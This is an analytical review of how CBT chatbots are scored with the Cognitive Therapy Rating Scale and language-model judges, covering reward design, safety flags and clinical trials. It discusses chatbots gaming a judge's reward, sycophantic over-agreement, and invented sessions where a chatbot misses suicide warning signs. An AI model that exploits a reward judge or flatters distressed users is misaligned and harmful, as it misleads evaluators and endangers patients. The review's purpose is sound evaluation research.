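For *Psy-Chronicle* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 100 invented student counselling sessions and gave them an average of 4.90 per item, or about 54 out of 66. By comparison, Goldberg and colleagues' community clinicians averaged 39 six months after CBT training. The invented sessions averaged 5.60 on six items that did not include Agenda, Feedback or Homework. The researchers note that scores so close to the top "separate sessions little".

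In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 17 role-played sessions that licensed professionals posted on YouTube. These therapists averaged about 3.6 on the six items that Lee and colleagues selected for their chatbot, CAMEL. It would be surprising if invented sessions were really two points per item better than professionals' demonstrations. The prompts and conversations differed, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

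Bedi and colleagues also had five language models write the therapist's replies in these 17 sessions. The human therapists scored higher than every model on five of the six items. The exception was Guided Discovery, where the best models scored 3.88 and the therapists 3.41. This is odd because human raters in several studies found chatbots weak at guided discovery. A separate analysis of empathy found that the models asked too many follow-up questions, so GPT-4o may have given the models credit for asking questions, whether or not the questions led the patient to an insight.

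Bedi and colleagues relied on Lee and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-4o's scores correlated highly with experts'. They did not compare GPT-4o's scores with clinicians' scores on the transcripts in their own study. A judge that worked on Lee and colleagues' conversations may not work on others, and some researchers use a different judge. Liu and colleagues, for example, used the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

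### Would more judges help?

Adding more model judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts and three language models rated 330 written descriptions of patients. The models agreed with one another almost perfectly under every condition, with median agreement above 0.93. But when a model had written the descriptions from a minimal prompt, agreement among all five raters on an item about threat fell to 0.10. The models still agreed with one another on that item, so the disagreement was between them and the experts.

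Averaging the experts' ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts and two language models rated replies that offered emotional support. On the quality hardest to judge, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.40, while the models' agreement with the experts' average was 0.63 and 0.65. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the models did better than the experts, because an average of two ratings is easier to agree with than a single rating.

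*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* used a much larger panel of sixteen people, who scored ten CBT sessions on eleven criteria derived from the CTRS. A language model's scores followed a broadly similar pattern. The researchers calculated agreement across all 110 combinations of session and criterion, which can make a model look better at judging sessions than it is. If everyone scores homework lower than warmth, agreement on the combined scores will look good even if the raters disagree about which session was best.

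*Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) has the most realistic material: recordings of hour-long CBT-based sessions with people who had serious mental illness. Supervisors rated 30 complete sessions on a 60-item scale, which produced 1,800 judgments, but a judge's ability to tell good sessions from bad ones still has to be tested on only 30 sessions. Only ten of those sessions have ratings from two supervisors.

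### How scores become a reward

Huang and colleagues used Claude's scores to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model. They did this by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and a program makes those that earn a higher reward more likely. Here the reward depended on nine CTRS items and four safety flags, for failures such as not responding to a crisis. We can write it as

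reward = average of (item score / 6) − 0.1 × number of safety flags.

Suppose the judge gives a conversation these scores:

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
| Agenda | 3 |
| Feedback | 4 |
| Understanding | 5 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 5 |
| Collaboration | 4 |
| Pacing and Efficient Use of Time | 4 |
| Focusing on Key Cognitions or Behaviors | 4 |
| Strategy for Change | 3 |
| Homework | 1 |

The scores add up to 33 out of a possible 54, so the average is 33/54, or 0.61. If the judge raises one safety flag, the reward is 0.61 − 0.10 = 0.51.

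The formula in the paper adds the nine item scores instead of averaging them, which would make the reward 5.5 − 0.1 = 5.4. With a sum, a chatbot could make up for ignoring a crisis by gaining one point on one item, instead of the six points it would need with an average.

The researchers almost certainly used the average. Elsewhere they call the reward a weighted average, and their plot of it runs only from 0 to 0.7. They also write that a penalty of 0.2 per flag often made the reward negative early in training. The untrained chatbot averaged 0.16 per item and 1.5 flags per conversation, so an average would give 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, while a sum would still have been above 1 after the penalty.

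At each step of training, the chatbot held four conversations with each of 16 simulated patients, and the judge scored them all. The program compared each conversation with the other three for the same patient. For example, if the four rewards were 0.51, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.31, with an average of 0.40, the program would make the replies in the first two conversations more likely and those in the other two less likely. It would adjust the replies in the first conversation most, because its reward was furthest from the average.

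Comparing conversations with the same patient keeps the chatbot from getting credit for an easy patient. But the program rewards every word in a good conversation equally, so it also reinforces any clumsy replies in it. These errors should mostly cancel out over enough conversations. The chatbot held 17,920 conversations over 280 training steps, in less than four and a half hours. The researchers put the total cost at about $700, most of it for the judge.

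### Did the chatbot get better?

The two practitioners rated 20 conversations by the original chatbot and 20 by the trained one, without knowing which was which. The average score on the nine items rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1. (In the February version, Huang and colleagues reported a rise from 0.10 to 0.60.) Every item improved, with Focusing rising the most, from 0.13 to 0.67, and Interpersonal Effectiveness the least, from 0.38 to 0.67, partly because it started highest.

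Other raters also preferred the trained version, but they disagreed about how good it was.

| Rater | Conversations per version | Before training | After training | After, per item (0 to 6) | After, scaled up to 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two practitioners | 20 | 0.15 | 0.57 | 3.4 | 38 |
| An outside clinician | 10 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 4.1 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 39 |
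| o3-mini | 30 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 4.6 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 4.7 | 52 |

The three language models scored the same 60 conversations. If we take the last column at face value, the trained chatbot just misses the cut-off of 40 with Claude as the judge and passes easily with the other two, so a developer could get a pass by choosing either of those.

The February figure of 0.60 doesn't show whether the practitioners' average would reach the cut-off of 40, because it covers only nine of the scale's eleven items. It means 3.6 out of 6 per item, or 32.4 across the nine. The total would be 39.6, almost exactly the cut-off, if the two missing items also averaged 3.6. But those items could add anything from 0 to 12, so the total could be anywhere from 32 to 44. With the newer figure of 0.57, the range is 31 to 43. An average also doesn't show how many individual conversations would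 have reached 40, and the cut-off is for complete therapy sessions, not five replies to a simulated patient.

The outside clinician's scores for the ten conversations before training have a reported standard deviation of 0.012, which is less than one point out of 54. This is puzzling because ten different conversations would probably vary more. The figure may be a standard error, or the clinician may have given nearly the same scores every time. The ratings support the finding that the trained chatbot was better, but they provide little information about how much its conversations varied.

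### The two skills left out of the reward

Huang and colleagues left Guided Discovery and Application out of the reward because the practitioners agreed least about them. A chatbot can't learn much from scores that depend mostly on who gave them, but both skills are central to CBT. The reward contains nothing that directly discourages a chatbot from telling patients what is wrong with their thinking.

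The choice of items also depends on the cutoff for agreement. The February version excluded items with an alpha below 0.4, while the newer version excludes only those at 0.35 or below. The alpha for Interpersonal Effectiveness fell from 0.51 to 0.37 in the newer version, so the item stays in, but the earlier cutoff would have excluded it too. Each alpha is based on just 23 conversations, so these cutoffs can't reliably separate ratable skills from unratable ones.

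Claude's scores for the two missing skills rose anyway. The researchers tested the chatbot with two patient simulators that they had not used in training. With one, Guided Discovery rose from 0.09 to 0.71 and Application from 0.08 to 0.58, and the results with the other were similar. This is encouraging. A chatbot that learns to ask about a patient's thoughts, which the Focusing item rewards, may plausibly also get better at guided discovery.

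However, those scores come from Claude, which also supplied the reward, and the paper doesn't report how closely Claude's ratings match clinicians' ratings on these two items. It also gives no human scores for the two items after training. Claude may have scored them higher because the conversations had improved in other ways, which would be a halo effect.

In one of the paper's example conversations, a patient mentions trying to make a project perfect. The trained chatbot asks the patient to recall a moment when they thought their work had to be perfect, and what happened next. This is a good question because it follows up on what the patient just said. In another conversation, the chatbot tells the patient, "You're describing a pattern of catastrophizing—assuming the worst without evidence." The researchers count this as identifying automatic thoughts. By Young and Beck's standards, it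 is closer to the mistake of the therapist who argued with the student, because the chatbot supplies the conclusion instead of helping the patient examine the thought.

They are also generous about the agenda. In the same conversation, they credit the chatbot with setting one when it offers to "break this down" and provide some perspective and support, although it doesn't ask the patient what to work on or put a specific problem on the agenda.

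### Learning the skill or learning the judge

Random errors in a judge's scores slow training, but they mostly cancel out over thousands of conversations. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the judge always gives half a point too much for a certain phrase, training will make the phrase more common whether or not it helps anyone. This happens even if the chatbot doesn't understand the judge, because training reinforces whatever scored well.

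Training on skill scores without the safety penalty raised the chatbot's average skill score from 0.16 to 0.53. But according to the same judge, the chatbot failed to respond adequately to a crisis in 70% of conversations, compared with 60% before training and 10% when the reward included the penalty. Its score for Understanding was still 0.87, higher than with the penalty, so a chatbot can evidently score well on Understanding without noticing that the patient is in danger.

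Huang and colleagues also tested whether adding jargon would raise their judge's scores. They added CBT terms to two or three of the therapist's messages in each of 320 conversations, without trying to improve the therapy. The average number of terms rose from 1.9 to 6.4, but the score fell slightly, from 0.232 to 0.228. Longer, smoother messages didn't raise the score either. The chatbot therefore can't have raised its score merely by using more jargon or writing more. The researchers point out that this doesn't rule out subtler ways of raising the score without improving the therapy.

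On the same conversations, the practitioners' scores rose by 0.42 and Claude's by 0.43. This is the best evidence that the chatbot learned more than how to exploit errors unique to Claude, because otherwise the practitioners' scores would have risen much less. The practitioners and Claude agreed less closely on individual items. After training, the practitioners gave Homework 0.36 and Claude gave it 0.17, while Claude gave higher scores than they did for Understanding and Interpersonal Effectiveness.

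Human ratings won't reveal an error that people and the judge share. Both used the same scale on the same short transcripts, and both may overrate a conversation that sounds like CBT. The practitioners had also helped to develop the system. They weren't told which version they were rating, but they could probably guess, because the original mostly offered reassurance and the trained one worked through recognisable CBT steps. The patients were simulated, so nobody knows whether a real patient would have found the trained version more helpful.

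The original chatbot was also easy to improve. Its instructions didn't mention an agenda, feedback or homework, and it scored close to zero on all three. The researchers tried having a program search for better instructions without changing the model. Claude's average for the nine items rose from 0.23 to 0.49 with better instructions and to 0.59 with reinforcement learning, so better instructions alone achieved nearly three-quarters of the gain. They also produced a higher score for Homework than reinforcement learning did, 0.34 compared with 0.17.

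Training the model to imitate human CBT therapists lowered its score from 0.23 to 0.15. Perhaps a therapist's lines from an hour-long conversation make little sense in a ten-message chat, or the judge may underrate the way human therapists talk.

A test on human sessions doesn't settle this. The judge scored 133 transcripts from AnnoMI, a public dataset. The dataset's providers had labelled 110 sessions as high quality and 23 as low quality. In a random pair with one session of each kind, the judge would score the high-quality one higher 93% of the time. However, AnnoMI consists of demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a different therapy, and many of the low-quality sessions show obvious mistakes. The judge flagged inappropriate medical advice in nearly half of the low-quality sessions. Telling such sessions from good ones is much easier than ranking two ordinary CBT sessions.

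The good AnnoMI sessions averaged 0.41, while the same judge gave DeepSeek-R1 an average of 0.83 when the model had only the short instruction to act as a CBT therapist. The human counsellors weren't trying to deliver CBT, so these scores don't show that the chatbot was twice as good as they were.

The judge's correlation of 0.56 with clinicians also comes from conversations by seven different models, some much better than others. After training, the conversations should be more alike and therefore harder to rank. They may also reflect errors in the judge's scoring, which could have influenced the chatbot thousands of times during training. Huang and colleagues have scores from both the practitioners and the judge for the same 20 trained conversations, but they report only the averages. They could check whether the practitioners and the judge still rank these conversations in a similar order,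 although a precise answer would require many more than 20. If the correlation were close to zero, further training on the judge's scores would probably stop improving clinicians' ratings of the chatbot, even if the judge's scores kept rising.

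## What does a CTRS score leave out?

A chatbot can pass the CTRS while missing a patient's suicidal thoughts, because none of the eleven items covers safety. The total score also doesn't show whether patients get better, whether the chatbot agrees with them too readily, or whether each session builds on the last.

### A good score for an unsafe session

No CTRS item covers how the therapist responds to a patient's suicidal wishes, signs of abuse or questions about medication, although suicidal wishes can affect the priorities on the agenda. Professional codes and supervisors deal with these matters separately for human therapists.

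In an invented session, a teacher on sick leave and the chatbot agree to work on his feeling of being useless at home. The chatbot asks what went through his mind when his wife left for work, and he writes, "They'd be better off without me." It asks him for evidence for and against this, and he remembers that his daughter comes to him for help with maths. He also mentions giving his fishing gear to his brother because he won't be needing it. The chatbot calls this generous. They agree that he will write down each time someone at home asks for his help.

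A rater could reasonably give this session a 5 for Agenda, Interpersonal Effectiveness, Collaboration, Guided Discovery and Focusing, a 4 for Feedback, Pacing, Strategy, Application and Homework, and a 3 for Understanding, for a total of 48. Even if the rater were alarmed enough to give a 0 for both Understanding and Strategy, the total would be 41, which is still a pass.

Yet the teacher showed two warning signs of suicide, and the chatbot never asked whether he was thinking of killing himself. It treated his thought that his family would be better off without him as just another one to test. By comparison, Therabot responds to suicidal messages with a button to call emergency services or a crisis line, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

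The scale penalises some bad responses to a crisis, such as HELPERT's abrupt endings in the study by Iftikhar and colleagues. But a chatbot that continues smoothly despite the crisis, as in the teacher's session, loses few points.

### Four safety flags

Huang and colleagues added four yes/no safety flags to the CTRS for TherapyGym. A rater raises a flag if the chatbot gives medical opinions or recommends medication, or if it fails to address a crisis, abuse or functional impairment, such as no longer being able to work. They based the flags on the American Mental Health Counselors Association's code of ethics and on earlier studies of harmful replies by language models. They also consulted a CBT specialist.

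The two practitioners who rated the chatbot before and after its training also checked its safety. The table shows how often they raised each safety flag and how often Claude, the language model whose scores guided the training, raised it.

| Flag | Practitioners, before | Practitioners, after | Claude, before | Claude, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Abuse | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
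| Functional impairment | 80% | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Crisis | 50% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Average | 38% | 20% | 38% | 13% |

The average violation rate that practitioners recorded fell from 0.38 to 0.20. This rate is an average over four flags, one of which nobody raised, so it doesn't mean that only 20% of the trained chatbot's conversations had a safety problem. The trained chatbot still got an average of 0.8 flags per conversation, down from 1.5.

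The practitioners raised the most important flag, the one for crisis, in about ten of the original chatbot's 20 conversations and four of the trained one's. Both counts appear to be out of all conversations, including those with patients who were in no danger. If both versions met the same patients, at least ten of the 20 were in crisis, so the trained chatbot failed between 20% and 40% of the patients in crisis.

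Claude found fewer crisis failures after training than the practitioners did. In an earlier check against clinicians' labels, it caught 21 of 26 crisis failures and raised 31 false alarms. Huang and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed failures, which makes sense for screening, when a person can check each alarm. During training, nobody checked the alarms, and the chatbot lost as much reward for a false alarm as for a real failure.

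The zeros for medical advice are only weak evidence that real users would not receive any. The judge can recognise such advice, since it flagged all 30 conversations into which the researchers had inserted some, but a simulated patient in a ten-message chat may never ask about pills. Therabot's staff had to correct inappropriate replies to real users, including medical advice.

Four flags also can't cover every danger. Sobowale and Humphrey (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents*, mention a chatbot hosted by the National Eating Disorder Association that made recommendations supporting disordered eating. A chatbot that told someone with anorexia to keep a calorie diary would probably trigger none of the flags. It could even score well on Homework if the assignment was clear and relevant to the session.

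### Agreeing too much

Herbener told Dolan that chatbots may need new assessments, partly because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or affirm them excessively. Clinicians often think it's important to challenge a client's beliefs, which a sycophantic chatbot won't do.

Suppose a student wants to skip a seminar because she is sure she'll make a fool of herself. The chatbot replies that it makes sense for her to protect herself and that she knows her own limits, and it offers to help write an excuse to the tutor. A rater might score this reply well on Understanding for recognising her fear, on Interpersonal Effectiveness for its warmth and on Collaboration for respecting her wishes. But if she stays at home, she can't find out whether her prediction was right, and her relief will make it more tempting to skip the next seminar too.

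This is most likely to lower the score on Guided Discovery, because the chatbot never helps the student examine her prediction. The chatbot should also lose points on Strategy for Change, since giving the tutor an excuse is not a promising plan. A strict rater could mark down Collaboration as well, because the chatbot helped the student avoid the seminar instead of working with her on her fear. But if the rater is charmed and gives an extra point on each of the three relationship items, those points offset a three-point loss on Guided Discovery.

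Sycophancy is also hard for a CTRS rater to recognise in a single transcript, because sometimes the patient is right. A better test would use two versions of a simulated patient who describe the same quarrel with a supervisor. One is sure the supervisor was unfair, and the other is sure the quarrel was her own fault. A chatbot that agrees with both is following the patient's opinion instead of the facts.

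### Tone and power

Professionals who read real users' conversations noticed similar problems. For *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot on GPT-4 with the help of five mental health professionals. Cognitive restructuring is the part of CBT in which patients identify a distorted thought, examine it and replace it with a more accurate one. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 held 95 conversations with the chatbot, and four other professionals reviewed the logs.

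The reviewers thought the chatbot followed the steps of the technique, asked Socratic questions and conversed naturally. They also found it too positive, and they saw a power imbalance in its leading questions and evaluative remarks, with the chatbot in charge. It sometimes gave oversimplified advice or misunderstood how the user felt.

Kind-sounding praise such as "Well done, that's a much healthier thought" (an invented example) makes the chatbot a teacher marking an answer. A user might start looking for thoughts that earn praise instead of ones they believe. The chatbot also wrote an average of 248 words per conversation, while users wrote 94, although both sent similar numbers of messages.

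The CTRS covers some of these faults. Leading questions lower the Guided Discovery score, and misunderstandings lower the Understanding score. But no item clearly covers praise that evaluates the patient, which one rater might see as warmth and another as a failure of collaboration. Wang and colleagues didn't use the CTRS, so we can't tell how much these faults would have lowered the scores. Their users also had mostly mild symptoms, and a severely depressed person might react worse to relentless cheerfulness.

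### Do people get better?

Herbener also told Dolan that skill in delivering therapy "is not the same as clinical effectiveness", which probably depends on patients' expectations and the therapeutic relationship as well. Measuring effectiveness requires a clinical trial.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known trial of a chatbot built on a language model. The researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could then continue for another four weeks without prompts.

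*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, the National Elf Service's review of the trial, reports that Therabot's users improved by 6.1 points in four weeks on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, while the waiting group improved by 2.6. After eight weeks, the improvements were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Therabot's users also did better on anxiety, by 0.84 standard deviations at four weeks, and on concerns about weight, by 0.82.

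These effects are large, but a waiting list is a weak comparison because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people given a new app may expect to feel better. About 27% of the participants were also receiving other treatment. Staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted users when something went wrong, so the results apply to a supervised chatbot. Heinz and colleagues want future trials to compare Therabot with an active treatment. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care*, a 2026 review, also calls for such comparisons.

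An app can show less benefit when the comparison group also gets CBT materials. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a trial in which 540 adults used either an app from Limbic or ordinary CBT workbooks for six weeks. People used the app about three times as much as the workbooks, but symptoms improved by a similar amount in both groups.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants. Depression fell by 0.40 standard deviations more with a chatbot than without one, but anxiety showed almost no difference (0.03). The review provides little evidence about chatbots built on language models, because eight of the trials tested chatbots that select from existing replies and Therabot's trial was not included.

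None of this shows whether higher CTRS scores lead to better recovery. The Therabot trial measured symptoms, alliance, engagement and satisfaction, but not competence. The CTRS might not suit Therabot perfectly, because Therabot uses "third-wave" CBT, newer forms that often emphasise accepting thoughts over testing them. Rollwage and colleagues have both CTRS scores and recovery rates for Limbic's system, but the two come from different groups of people.

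Chatbots allow a better study of whether higher CTRS scores lead to greater improvement in symptoms. Researchers can't easily assign a human therapist a level of skill, but a developer could randomly assign users to two versions of a chatbot with different CTRS scores, apply the same safety checks to both, and compare symptoms after several weeks. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 400 users per version, which is a lot for a therapy trial but not for an app. The versions would otherwise have to be alike, for example in the length of their replies, or researchers couldn't attribute a difference in symptoms to CBT skill.

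### More than one session

A CTRS score applies to one session, while CBT for depression can take 20. Over that time, a therapist has to follow up on experiments, change a plan that isn't working, and prepare the patient to manage alone.

A chatbot could score well every week without doing any of this. It might help someone plan a short presentation in the first session to test a fear of public speaking, then discuss the person's sister in the second and their sleep in the third, and never ask how the presentation went. A rater who saw only the third session would notice that the chatbot hadn't reviewed any homework and might give that item only a 2. With a 4 on each of the other ten items, the total would still be 42.

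Losing information between sessions is a particular risk with chatbots, because a language model has no access to last week's conversation unless the program supplies it. Therabot's program sent the conversation history to the model with each new message. But a chatbot that has the history may still use it poorly.

It may also be unclear what counts as a session. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages on 24 days and spent about 6.2 hours with it, or roughly 15 minutes per day of use. Scoring each day's chat separately would penalise Therabot for not setting an agenda every time someone wrote for a few minutes. Combining a week's messages into one session would avoid this, but the Pacing item still wouldn't suit untimed chats.

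Raters could instead read a user's conversations in order and judge whether the chatbot kept working on the main problem. The Beck Institute similarly requires human therapists to submit a written case summary with the recording. For a chatbot, the raters should write the summary themselves, because a language model can produce a convincing plan that it never followed.

There is little long-term evidence of any kind. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Johnson, 2026) reviews 66 studies of general-purpose language models. Thirty-seven used written cases or simulations, and only seven collected data as people used the models. Johnson concludes that the evidence is too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use for therapy or crisis response.

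### What to use alongside the scale

Several existing measures cover parts of what the CTRS misses.

| Measure | Who provides the answers | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety flags | Clinicians or an LLM judge | Failures that CTRS items don't cover | Dangers without a flag |
| Alliance questionnaire | The patient | How the patient experiences the relationship | Excessive agreement |
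| Symptom questionnaire | The patient | Whether the patient is improving | The reason for the improvement |
| CAPE | Testers playing patients | Privacy, honesty about being an AI, accessibility and crisis referral | How skilfully the chatbot uses CBT |

Safety checks need far more conversations than a clinician can rate. In the Therabot trial, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and corrected 13 inappropriate replies. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so if Therabot answered each one once, about one reply in 2,000 needed correcting. Someone who read 500 randomly chosen replies would have had about a one in five chance of finding any that needed correcting. Developers therefore have to monitor real use as well as test the chatbot beforehand. Wang and colleagues did this on a small scale by having a model scan messages for signs of suicide risk and team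 members check the logs several times a day.

An alliance questionnaire adds the patient's view, which a CTRS rater can only infer from the transcript. On one such questionnaire, Therabot's users gave it an average of 3.59, similar to the ratings outpatients give human therapists. But patients may also feel close to a chatbot that never disagrees with them, so a high alliance score and a low Guided Discovery score would be a good reason to check for sycophancy.

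A chatbot can easily give symptom questionnaires every week. Interpreting the scores requires a comparison group, because symptoms can improve without the chatbot, as they did in the waiting group of the Therabot trial. The PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire used in that trial, can also serve as a safety check because it includes a question about suicidal thoughts.

Sobowale and Humphrey's CAPE framework covers the widest range of issues. Its 34 items include whether the chatbot tells users it is an AI, explains what happens to their data, remembers personal information if they want it to, and writes simply enough for a sixth-grader. In June 2024, the researchers tested the four most popular therapy chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store by playing two patients with depression. They asked each chatbot "Are you my friend?" and usually made a suicidal statement near the end of the conversation.

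The chatbots scored 0.75 to 1 out of 1 for alliance and boundaries, but 0.67 to 0.75 for monitoring and risk. They all scored 0 for openness about their training data. These chatbots are now old, so the scores matter less than the method. Most items are yes/no questions, which are easy to answer but reveal little about skill.

CAPE also averages the answers within each section, so a chatbot can get a decent score despite a serious failure. The section on risk covers tracking progress, noticing severe symptoms and referring suicidal users to a person. If each of these counted equally, a chatbot that did the first two but ignored a suicidal statement would still score 0.67. Developers should separately report how the chatbot responds to suicidal statements.
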